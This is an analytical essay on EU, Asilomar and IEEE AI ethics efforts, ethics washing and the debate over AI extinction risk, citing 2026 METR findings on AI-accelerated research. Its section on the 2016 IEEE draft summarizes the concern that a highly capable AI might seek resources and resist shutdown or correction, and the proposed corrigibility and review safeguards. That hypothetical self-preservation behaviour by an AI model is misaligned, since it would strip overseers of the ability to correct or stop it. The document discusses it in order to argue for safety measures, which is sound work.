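In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha 2019), Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the AI HLEG at the Commission, defended a process she had helped to run. She argued that ethics and law are both necessary and that neither is sufficient. Laws can lag behind technology or suit a problem badly, and ethical guidance can cover what they miss. In her view, critics who faulted an ethics text for not being a law were themselves confusing ethics with law, as they accused others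 of doing.

She also pointed out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and that an expert group cannot make law. After commenters warned of ethics washing, a small legal task force edited the draft to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace legal duties. The final text says it does not aim to replace or deter regulation. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and there was no moratorium on new ones.

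Her best evidence is the group's second report, the policy recommendations of June 2019. In it, the group called for exploring binding rules on the guidelines' "critical concerns", such as the tracking of individuals. It also asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. A group that existed only to prevent legislation would have been unlikely to recommend these measures.

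The point about the mandate is a better defense of the group than of the Commission, which chose to begin with voluntary guidelines. Smuha also noted that every member signed and that none used the right to publish a dissent. That includes Metzinger, which fits his view that the text was poor but better than anything else available. The group worked by consensus, which prevents any faction from imposing its wording but also makes it easier for a member to get a sentence removed.

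One part of her defence sounds like the accusation. She praised the trial of the guidelines' checklist, which ran until December 2019, as an alternative to "rushing into a regulatory process". It is reasonable to test a checklist before basing law on it, but a company hoping to delay regulation would have welcomed the trial just as much.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) raised a different worry, that critics had begun to treat moral philosophy itself as a public-relations trick. She accepted that companies engaged in ethics washing. But ethics is also a way of judging between policies, including whether to regulate or ban something. Metzinger's red lines were ethical claims, and he wanted more of them in the text.

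### Intent, effect and credibility

The objection combines three claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others:

1. Companies intended ethics work to delay law.
2. The ethics bodies did delay law.
3. Independent members made delay easier.

A critic would need internal documents or candid remarks to establish intent, and there are some. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) quotes an ethnographer who routinely heard people at Silicon Valley events present ethics as a way to "stave off" government regulation. Ochigame describes a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had begun with nobler aims. In a Forschung & Lehre interview, *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), Metzinger recalled companies openly threatening to leave Europe if it regulated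 them. He also conceded the strength of their argument that strict standards could drive research to countries with lax ones.

This evidence shows that some companies hoped to delay regulation, but not that they succeeded. Christoph Lütge, who headed an AI ethics centre in Munich that Facebook had funded with $7.5 million, told Times Higher Education that what counts is the outcome, whatever the company's motives. He was right about this, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

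It is much harder to show that the bodies caused delay, because that requires a law that was on its way and would have arrived sooner without them. The closest example comes from Klöver and Fanta, who report that the AI HLEG suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because members feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. Digitaleurope, the industry's main lobbying association in Brussels, saw little need for stricter laws and stood to gain from the pause. But the group's recommendations were due by June 2019 and came out on 26 June, so the pause may have lowered their quality but caused little delay.

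Later events also suggest that the expert group did not delay regulation for long. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised in 2019 to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The Commission instead published a White Paper for consultation in February 2020, then proposed a law in April 2021, less than three years after the group first met. Nobody can say whether the Commission would have moved faster without the group. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* claims nearly the opposite of the objection, that ethics principles were playing a "fundamental role" in how regulation developed in the EU and the United States.

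Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group. They said the Commission had left members to read about it in the press. If so, the group can't have done much to hold the Commission back or to bring about what followed. The two philosophers still thought the White Paper's best proposal was compulsory assessment of high-risk AI before sale.

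The claim about credibility needs evidence that somebody in power relied on the members' reputations when deciding against a law. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes one way this could happen, in which a company points to its membership of an ethics association whenever it needs to weaken demands for regulation. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh called the ethicists on the AI HLEG "a fig leaf", and Ochigame's colleague said much the same of non-profits in PAI. These insiders' judgements about how others were using them deserve weight, but none names an official who decided against a law because of the members' reputations. Google cancelled its AI ethics council in April 2019 after protests about one appointee, which shows at least that membership affects a body's standing.

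Of the three claims, the one about credibility matters most to an organization deciding whether to join. It can be true even of members with good motives, and a member can address it by leaving, as the digital-rights group Access Now later left PAI, or by staying and publicly calling for law. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC stayed on the AI HLEG and told reporters that voluntary guidelines were "far too little".

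### What the existential-risk organizations asked for

Groups campaigning against facial recognition or pretrial scores wanted restrictions immediately, because these tools were already harming people. FLI, CSER and GovAI worried mainly about later systems, so a few years without new rules for existing ones mattered less to them. But voluntary schemes were dangerous by the reasoning these organizations used to argue for early action. If early norms shape later institutions, as Dafoe argued, a norm of corporate self-regulation could last into the period when they most wanted strong rules.

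Their vocabulary was also easy for companies to adopt. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) observes that companies favour words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" over the language of justice. In early 2019, Shahar Avin and Belfield singled out safety and robustness as particularly important requirements in their comment for CSER, *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. They welcomed the draft guidelines as an "important, concrete step forward" and suggested additions, including mathematical proofs that software works as intended, teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and protection for whistleblowers.

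They never asked for a new law, partly because the consultation had invited technical and non-technical methods. Some of their suggestions, such as monitoring the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, could hardly have worked on a large scale without legal powers. Most of the rest would fit Ochigame's category of technical adjustments that companies can accept.

By 2020, researchers at all three organizations were supporting binding rules. In June, researchers from CSER, CFI and elsewhere said in a joint submission, *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020), that existing law was inadequate and that "we need new legislation". They defended the Commission's plan for independent testing and asked it not to exempt systems already in use. They also wanted the rules to cover suppliers of multi-purpose AI components, and wanted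 developers to record how much computing power they used.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was more cautious. It also backed independent testing before sale and rejected self-assessment for high-risk systems, but warned that disproportionate or inflexible rules could stifle innovation. Its most distinctive objection was that the Commission meant to define high-risk sectors as those where significant risks "can be expected to occur", although catastrophes are usually unlikely. For example, an AI failure at a nuclear power station might never be expected, but a single one would be enough to cause enormous harm.

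The Future of Life Institute's *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020) predicted that companies would ask for weaker regulation and urged the Commission to refuse. FLI wanted regulators to reassess systems that keep learning after they are sold. It also wanted to restrict a defence that lets producers escape liability when nobody could have discovered a defect at the time of sale. FLI argued that producers of systems that keep learning already know these systems may develop in unforeseen ways.

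The charge that these organizations seldom asked for binding rules therefore fits CSER's 2019 comment but not the submissions of 2020. FLI's earlier campaign against autonomous weapons was also an exception. The main change between 2019 and 2020 was that the Commission moved from consulting on voluntary guidelines to consulting on compulsory requirements. Defending a proposal that officials have already made is easier than demanding a new one, and less likely to annoy companies whose cooperation an organization wants. Although the organizations were following the Commission towards regulation in these submissions, their support may still have been useful in 2020, when the proposal faced pressure from industry.

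## The objection that extinction risk did not belong on the agenda

Aside from those who accused the bodies of ethics washing, critics objected to what the existential-risk organizations wanted the bodies to discuss. Some thought AI capable of escaping human control was a fantasy. Others thought it too uncertain to guide policy, or feared that discussing it would draw attention away from people AI was already harming. Still others objected to the money and ideas behind the concern, above all longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

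Critics often gave several of these reasons at once, but each needs its own answer. Someone could believe that dangerous AI is coming and still not want a few rich donors to decide how governments prepare for it.

### Floridi's case that such AI is unrealistic

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who taught at Oxford, sat on the AI HLEG. He and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum reportedly threatened to leave the group over this subject. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* he called "true AI", his term for AGI, "utterly implausible", and he used the same words in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). The group met between those dates, so he presumably held this view at the time.

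He was attacking an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Floridi agreed that humanity would be in deep trouble if such a machine appeared, but he said the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. His point was that the terrible consequences of a scenario don't make it likely. He had already made the comparison in the Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*.

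He was also unconvinced by the reply that such a machine could appear. He argued that an earthquake could strike Japan and you could turn out to be the first immortal human, but only the earthquake is worth preparing for. He wanted evidence from computer science that made superhuman AI "even remotely plausible". Past growth was not enough, because growth curves often flatten. He quoted a joke from The Economist, which projected from the rising weight of farmed turkeys that they would be as big as people within 150 years.

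His deepest argument was that computers succeed without any intelligence. A phone can beat a chess master while understanding nothing, and he thought no amount of improvement would make it intelligent. He once promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a Turing-test competition before 16 July 2018, but none did. He recalled the bet in print in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year.

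Floridi's argument that machines lack understanding does not answer the concern about extinction risk. He himself expected machines to outperform people at more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability. A program that can plan, write software and get around obstacles is just as hard to stop whether or not it "really" thinks. His demand for evidence was much more reasonable, especially in 2016.

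### The evidence of 2026

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, has since studied something close to the process Good described. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company that makes the Claude models. As Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data about models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

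The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the whole argument.

Floridi had warned against asking people with a financial interest whether a technology is possible, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR is a better source. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

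Progress has not yet flattened in the way Floridi expected. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, though their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

Even people who worried about fast progress had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

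AI that speeds up the design of AI is the kind of evidence Floridi asked for, and it establishes that the subject merited discussion. Expecting slow progress in 2019 was not foolish, but Floridi went further and scolded experts for saying "not yet" instead of "never", and "not yet" now looks much closer to right.

The same evidence does little to show how likely a catastrophe is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of recent predictions of extinction, divides the argument into three steps: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment (the system's aims conflict with human survival). Faster research supports the claim about an explosion, but it doesn't show what aims a superhuman system would have or whether people could control it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic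 that catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

A committee can accept that superhuman AI is possible and still decline to write about it, because nobody knows how probable a disaster is. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI and superintelligence as the frame for thinking about them.

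Loi and colleagues contrast two kinds of probability. The chance that a coin lands heads comes from repeated trials, while the chance of human-level AI by 2030 comes from asking experts for their opinions. Longtermists then multiply such opinions by the size of the possible loss:

expected loss = probability of the disaster × number of lives lost

With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 80 million lives. Including a trillion future people raises the figure to about ten billion. It keeps rising with the number of future people one assumes, until it outweighs any present injustice. Loi and his co-authors call this false precision, since the result depends mostly on guesses about the probability of extinction and the size of the future population.

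Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, answered the broader complaint in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He criticized a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed to keep catastrophic failures to no more than one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. NASA could not have settled the size of the risk with large trials, but it still had to decide whether to launch.

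Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the species. In an often-quoted survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI. That estimate is an opinion, as AlgorithmWatch would point out, but it would have to be 500,000 times too high for the risk to fall to Price's limit. The comparison also counts only people now alive, so the case for discussing extinction doesn't depend on longtermism.

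Price's argument is about what deserves consideration, and a committee that accepts it still has to decide what to recommend. He also relies on expert warnings, while conceding that major figures disagree about the risk. He thinks the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

His low bar also admits dangers that existential-risk researchers have tended to neglect. Loi and colleagues describe a path from human-rights violations to weaker democracies, then to failures of cooperation and an inability to deal with threats to humanity. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse. A committee that followed Price's rule would have to discuss these paths as well as AGI. It could do so without quantifying any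 of them, such as by asking officials to review the evidence every few years.

### Attention for people harmed now

The objection with the most moral force is that extinction risk diverted attention from people's current needs. Floridi called the fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting" and "a rich-world preoccupation", at a time when 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water. Taken literally, that comparison would also rule out most of an AI ethics committee's work, because making algorithms transparent doesn't supply water either. The objection is stronger when it concerns people harmed by AI itself, such as a defendant kept in jail because of a faulty risk score.

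Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes the public care less about AI's immediate harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. All the participants were in the United States except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

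Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

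The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's views of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. A negative value would support the distraction hypothesis.

| View of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

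After correcting for multiple tests, only the increase in Study 1 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (adjusted *p* = 0.051). This was the only result that pointed towards distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The headlines made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but they still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

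Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from tests of campaign messages. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilized people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction competes poorly with other issues for the public's attention.

But an expert group has a fixed number of meetings, whereas a reader can get through five headlines in a few minutes and worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The AI HLEG was so short of time in November 2018 that it put off its discussion of legislation, so any hour spent on AGI left less time for other topics. None of these studies measured how many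 hours any committee spent on AGI or what its members would otherwise have done.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm indirectly, by making AI sound powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. It argues that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and may also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. The article accepts that technology executives who argue for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but doubts that they owe their prominence to the extinction debate.

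Experts' own concerns mix present and future risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, each participant could choose three areas of concern for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, ahead of the centralization of power (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent) and dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6 per cent). A committee that represented these experts would consider many risks, including AI's most extreme dangers, but those dangers would not dominate its agenda.

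### Longtermism and who sets the agenda

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked the movement's values in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist prejudices remain widespread among people who pursue AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They also argue that the builders use words such as "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety procedures for such systems.

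The history is a good reason to look for prejudice in how a movement values people, but it can't establish whether a powerful machine could be controlled. The acronym also covers people who want opposite policies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone, has called for a shutdown of AI development, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants development to go faster.

The recommendation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* also conflicts with keeping AGI off the agenda, because a public body can't advise against building AGI without discussing it. Loi and colleagues make a related objection to "technological determinism", in which people treat AGI as destiny and ask only how to align it with human values, when governments could ask whether they want it at all. This is an argument for a wider discussion of AGI that includes the choice not to build it.

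As evidence of influence, the AlgorithmWatch paper reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and it lists FLI among the influential organizations in AI policy. It also describes a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed Max Katz with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The paper treats this as proof of a direct channel of influence. The placement does show access, but the Senate majority leader chose Heinrich for that role, and the paper identifies no decision that Katz changed.

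The evidence for 2016–2020 is mixed. The existential-risk organizations were a small circle with shared donors, but they had little formal power in the AI HLEG, the most important European body. Tallinn held one of its 52 seats and company employees held 23, so the companies gave more reason for concern about wealthy interests steering the group.

Writing from the perspective of the global South, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes wealthy parties for trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", though it says existential risks should not be dismissed entirely. It adds that the usual focus on immediate harms also fails to reflect the position of poorer countries. African and South American governments had little part in writing the early principles, and removing AGI from those texts would not have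 given them a say, though wider membership might have.

Loi and colleagues also challenge the "bridging" argument for working on near-term and long-term problems together. They accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other, but they think the partnership can't be equal, because anyone who gives preventing extinction an overwhelming expected value will always put it above present harms. This is a fair description of someone who acts strictly on such calculations, but it fits the European submissions of 2020 less well, since the independent testing that CSER and GovAI supported would also protect people from existing systems. Still, these organizations seldom had to choose between present and future people in those consultations, and the critics may be right about what they would do if they had to.

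### The facts in dispute

The sides disagree partly about values, in particular how much future people count and whether gains elsewhere can ever outweigh a violation of someone's rights. They also disagree about facts, and evidence could change some minds.

Experts disagree on whether current methods lead to AGI. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that these methods do not lead to it "at all", while another thought the biggest risk was that people rule catastrophe out. METR's results support those who expect rapid progress, but they would be stronger evidence if the speed-up extended to open-ended work, where success is hard to score.

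They also disagree about whether people could keep control of systems much more capable than themselves. Low risk from the models of July 2026 is only weak evidence about the risk from their successors, particularly if AI continues to shorten the time between generations.

Whether extinction risk drew attention away from other issues depends on what committees would otherwise have done with the time. Their minutes and successive drafts could show whether a passage on AGI displaced work on, say, facial recognition or only added a paragraph.

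Finally, they disagree about whether fear of extinction helps or hinders regulation. *Nature*'s editors thought that the image of an all-powerful machine weakened the case for regulating companies. AlgorithmWatch thinks that distant risks suit companies because they don't threaten current profits. Whether they threaten profits depends on the remedy, since a legal limit on training its most capable models could cost a company far more than a voluntary promise to study safety.

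## Principles the groups helped to write at Asilomar and the IEEE

The existential-risk organizations had the most control over wording early on, in two texts. On 13 December 2016 the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* with a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. The second text, the Asilomar AI Principles, came out of FLI's conference at Asilomar in January 2017.

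### How FLI made the list

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted a list of principles before its guests arrived at Asilomar. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the FLI team read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, collected their many views on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps that could become principles. The team then surveyed the invited guests, who suggested improvements and further principles, and it revised the list heavily.

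The conference ran from 5 to 8 January and drew more than 100 people, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Small groups revised the draft, adding several principles, improving others and sometimes writing competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked everyone how strongly they supported each version and kept the 23 principles that had at least 90 per cent support.

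Clauses on existential risk and superintelligence passed the 90 per cent threshold, even though a threshold that high ought to favour bland wording. The guest list probably explains this. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its founders gave talks or sat on panels, and that people from FHI and CFI also attended. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CSER's researchers and advisers "helped develop and agree" the principles. The 90 per cent therefore measures agreement among people FLI had chosen, and is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

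FLI chose the reports, the guests and the threshold, and it wrote the first list. This gave it some control over the text, but its guests added principles and rewrote others.

### The five longer-term principles

Five of the 23 principles concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and the last five come under the heading "longer-term issues". The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints them all. In short, the last five are:

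- *Capability caution* (19): since there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".
- *Importance* (20): advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources.
- *Risks* (21): efforts to plan for and reduce risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be in proportion to their expected impact.
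- *Recursive self-improvement* (22): AI designed to improve or copy itself, in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity, "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".
- *Common good* (23): people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity instead of one state or organization.

The capability caution principle commits a signatory to very little. It concerns only what signatories believe, and someone who expects AGI in ten years can sign it alongside someone who expects it in 300. It excludes only people who, like Floridi, are sure that AI will stop short of some level.

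Signatories interpreted the principle differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a matter of scientific caution but told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared the principle to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case, and concluded that "we should assume that AI will become maximally capable". That goes well beyond the wording, because not assuming a limit on AI's capabilities is different from assuming there is none. A government that followed Yampolskiy would spend far more on safety than one that followed Weld.

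The principle on recursive self-improvement is more demanding. Only three of the 23 principles contain the word "must": the longer-term principles on risks and on self-improvement, and one about personal data and liberty. Signatories accept that some systems need stricter treatment than ordinary software, and that the danger comes from how fast these systems could improve or multiply. The principle does not ban such systems, and it does not specify the control measures, who would impose them or who would check them.

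The word "designed" leaves another gap in principle 22. METR found that Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own AI research in 2026, but Anthropic also sells them for general use. A developer in that position could argue that it never designed its model to improve itself, so the principle did not apply.

The principle on risks is the closest to the existential-risk organizations' own reasoning. It calls for effort in proportion to "expected impact", which means probability multiplied by loss, the calculation that AlgorithmWatch later criticized. A signatory who thinks extinction very unlikely may therefore still be committed to substantial effort to reduce the risk, though probably not every signatory noticed this.

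Of the five principles, the one on the common good has the clearest source. The IEEE draft of December 2016 quotes a norm from page 254 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that people should develop such systems only for everyone's benefit and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The Asilomar principle uses nearly the same words in a different order. It adds that the benefit should be for everyone rather than "one state or organization", which fits the organizations' fear of a race. Wording by Bostrom, FHI's founder, thus appeared in two sets of guidelines within a month, and in a legislature's records in 2018.

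### Who signed, and who was missing

CSER counted more than 1,500 signers of the Asilomar principles by the end of January 2017. In August 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) listed signers including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the late Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind" and cited endorsements from research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI.

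Saying that these leaders "adopted" the Asilomar principles overstates their commitment, because they signed as individuals, and a signature by a company's head of research does not bind the company. A later count on Kris Yotam's wiki lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other signers, so researchers made up under a third. Still, 1,797 is a large number of researchers to sign a list that includes existential risk, and it was wrong to tell a committee in 2018 that serious AI researchers never worried about the subject.

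Absences from the Asilomar meeting are harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* page describes its conferences as "invite-only", and FLI said this one brought together leaders from academia and industry. California's resolution lists AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers. Neither description mentions officials, trade unions or people harmed by existing systems, though Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union, signed the principles. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote afterwards that he looked forward to "more partners from around the world" joining, which suggests the meeting had not been very international.

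None of the 23 Asilomar principles deals with discrimination or biased data, although privacy, explanations for court decisions and shared prosperity each have at least one. This gap fits the guest list, since people who campaigned on the treatment of defendants or job applicants would probably have raised the subject. The Montreal Declaration, which a Canadian group announced ten months later, called for eliminating all types of discrimination. Asilomar's omission also made it easier to dismiss its list as the work of people who cared mostly about the far future, even though 18 of the principles were about other subjects.

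### California's endorsement

Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting the principles on 5 April 2018. Plural Policy's legislation-tracking page for *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and shows that the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Senate's support was unanimous.

The resolution has almost no legal effect. In it, the California Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for developing AI and for related public policy. It imposes no duties, gives no agency new powers, and allocates no money. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. Concurrent resolutions like this one do not go to the governor, so FLI's headline that the "State of California" endorsed the principles is a slight overstatement.

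The resolution was valuable as a precedent. The legislature of the state where many of the leading AI companies are based had endorsed a text stating that existential risks from AI need planning and mitigation, and had reprinted it in full. Advocates could quote that to officials elsewhere. But the easy vote was weak evidence of support for binding rules. The clause on self-improving AI would have had opponents if it had required companies to do anything, and legislators who supported it in a resolution had not agreed to support it in a bill.

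In 2023, six years after Asilomar, the Assembly tried to endorse the principles again. ChatGPT had by then made AI a much bigger political subject. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new resolution as "virtually identical" to the first and the principles as still relevant. It also said they were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, an aim that appears in none of the 23. The principles were still easy to praise, and even with AI advancing quickly, the resolution added nothing enforceable. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 that August. Nine days later the Senate sent it to its judiciary committee, the last action listed on Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) page.

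### Three editions of *Ethically Aligned Design*

The IEEE offered an audience that FLI could not gather alone. It has more than 400,000 members in over 160 countries, and its standards arm produced the technical standard behind Wi-Fi. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, said this was why he joined. In his blog post *Ethically Aligned Design* (Winfield, 2016), he wrote that most earlier ethics initiatives had been national and that he was especially glad of the IEEE's international "reach and traction".

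The 2016 draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* names two chairs of the committee on AGI and superintelligence. They were Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on making superhuman AI safe, and Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects. The four other members included Carrick Flynn of FHI and Yampolskiy. Bourgon, Mallah and Flynn, half of the committee, came from organizations concerned with existential risk. MIRI told its supporters that it had "helped draft" the committee's section.

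People from the same circle sat on other committees. Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin were on the general principles committee, and Tallinn was on the committee about building values into machines. Mallah also chaired the committee on autonomous weapons.

The AGI chapter is seven pages long and far more specific than anything in the Asilomar list. It starts from the premise that an AI system pursues the objective its designers give it, and that a mistake in the objective matters more as the system becomes more capable. A system can achieve almost any objective more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a very capable system might seek resources and resist shutdown unless its designers prevented this.

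The committee recommended that developers make such systems "corrigible", meaning that operators can shut them down or change them without the systems resisting. It also wanted tools for inspecting a system's reasoning, secure environments for testing, and systems that fail gracefully when conditions change. It thought developers should build safety in from the beginning, and cited the programming language C as a cautionary example. The designers of C marked the end of each piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, because this saved memory and made code more elegant. Attackers have exploited the resulting weakness ever since. The committee feared that developers of advanced AI would make similar choices that would be just as hard to reverse.

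The committee proposed that independent review boards follow any project to build very capable AI from the start. Each project would agree in advance on events that trigger a special review, such as rapid self-improvement, performance far above expectations or a system resisting correction. The committee also proposed that staff be able to warn other researchers about poor safety practice without fear of retaliation. These proposals are reasonable examples of the "strict safety and control measures" mentioned in the Asilomar principles.

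A second draft followed in December 2017 and kept a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. The first full edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, omitted it. According to the edition's acknowledgements, the IEEE could not include three chapters "for timing reasons": AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (virtual and similar environments). The IEEE said it might publish them later, once they had passed its review. It still listed Bourgon and Mallah as committee chairs and thanked them.

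The explanation may well be true. Nobody had a reason to suppress the chapter on extended reality, and Mallah sat on the initiative's executive committee, where he could have objected. But the AGI chapter had been in the document since 2016, while the committees on affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotion) and classical ethics had no chapter in the first draft and still finished in time for the 2019 edition. The two original subjects that dropped out, superintelligence and weapons, were also among the most disputed. This is grounds for some suspicion but falls well short of showing that anyone removed the AGI chapter on purpose.

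The finished edition has eight general principles, from human rights to competence, and none is about AGI. The closest is "awareness of misuse", under which creators of AI guard against all potential misuses and risks of systems in operation. The edition no longer includes the review boards or the advice on corrigibility. On the initiative's current page, the IEEE lists work on standards for generative AI, practical toolkits and a network of "AI Safety Champions". It also calls for "safety by design", a phrase close to the 2016 chapter's "safe by design", but the goals listed there do not include AGI or superintelligence.

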